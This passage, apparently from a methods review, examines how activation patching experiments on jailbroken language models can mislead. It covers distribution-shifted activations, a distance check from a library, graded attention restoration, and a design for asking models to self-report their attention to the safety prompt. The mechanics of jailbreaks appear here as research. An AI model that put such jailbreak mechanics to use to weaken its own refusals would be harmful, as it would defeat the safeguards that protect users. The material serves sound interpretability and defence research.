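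None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they were very unlikely to find such a section in the main text. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) provides a ten-step checklist for auditing patching experiments. An auditor following it would collect the code, prompts and random seeds, reproduce some of the results, and repeat the analysis with other metrics and prompts. This would be especially useful for attention studies, because several of their published formulas and settings make it unclear what the researchers measured.

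### How patching can mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights also applies to patching. Patching combines an attention pattern from one run with value vectors from another, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Its response could therefore be weak evidence of how a real jailbreak works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example in which a model's natural activations for some class of input fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the natural range. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away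 from their natural distribution.

An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from a natural one doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. For example, restored attention could make a jailbroken model refuse through a pathway that has no role in ordinary refusals, and the refusal rate would look the same. An unnatural state can also cause changes that the experiment never measures, such as a new tendency to refuse harmless requests. Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. Restoring attention could be a useful defence even if it works through an unusual pathway, but it would then not explain what the model normally does.

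*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, includes a check for this problem. It calculates how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the average $\mu$ of ordinary activations, taking their spread $\Sigma$ into account:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags distances above 2 by default and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. This rule doesn't separate false effects from real ones, because any patch that restores refusal will have a large effect. The threshold of 2 can also be too low. If activations follow a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about 10. Researchers would get a more sensible limit by comparing patched activations with held-out ordinary ones.

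Another safeguard is to restore attention in steps, returning a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the lost share. If refusals rise steadily while the activations stay within their natural range, a hidden pathway is a less likely explanation. If refusals rise only once the activations become unusual, the result is weak evidence that lost attention causes jailbreaks. The same caution applies to attention knockout, which cuts attention to zero when a real jailbreak may only halve it.

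### Adding self-reports to the same runs

Once researchers can raise and lower attention to the safety prompt, they can use the same experiment to ask the model about that attention. The model's reply can change in the refusal test, but for the self-reports researchers would keep it fixed by saving one harmful reply per request and reusing it in the high-attention and low-attention runs.

The software must keep the model's stored activations between the reply and the question. Many programs resend the whole conversation to the model at each turn. If that happened here, the model would reprocess the reply with normal attention, and the two conditions would become identical.

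The question's wording should also alternate, so that "yes" sometimes means the model attended to its instructions and sometimes means it didn't. Otherwise, a general tendency to apologise or agree could look like a change in self-knowledge. An unrelated question, such as whether the model noticed the request's punctuation, would show whether the manipulation changes its answers in general.

Suppose a model reports losing sight of its instructions in 60% of low-attention runs and 40% of high-attention runs, making the report 1.5 times as likely when attention is low. If changing attention in random heads produces the same rates, the reports reflect a disturbance to the model's activations, not how much it attended to its safety prompt.
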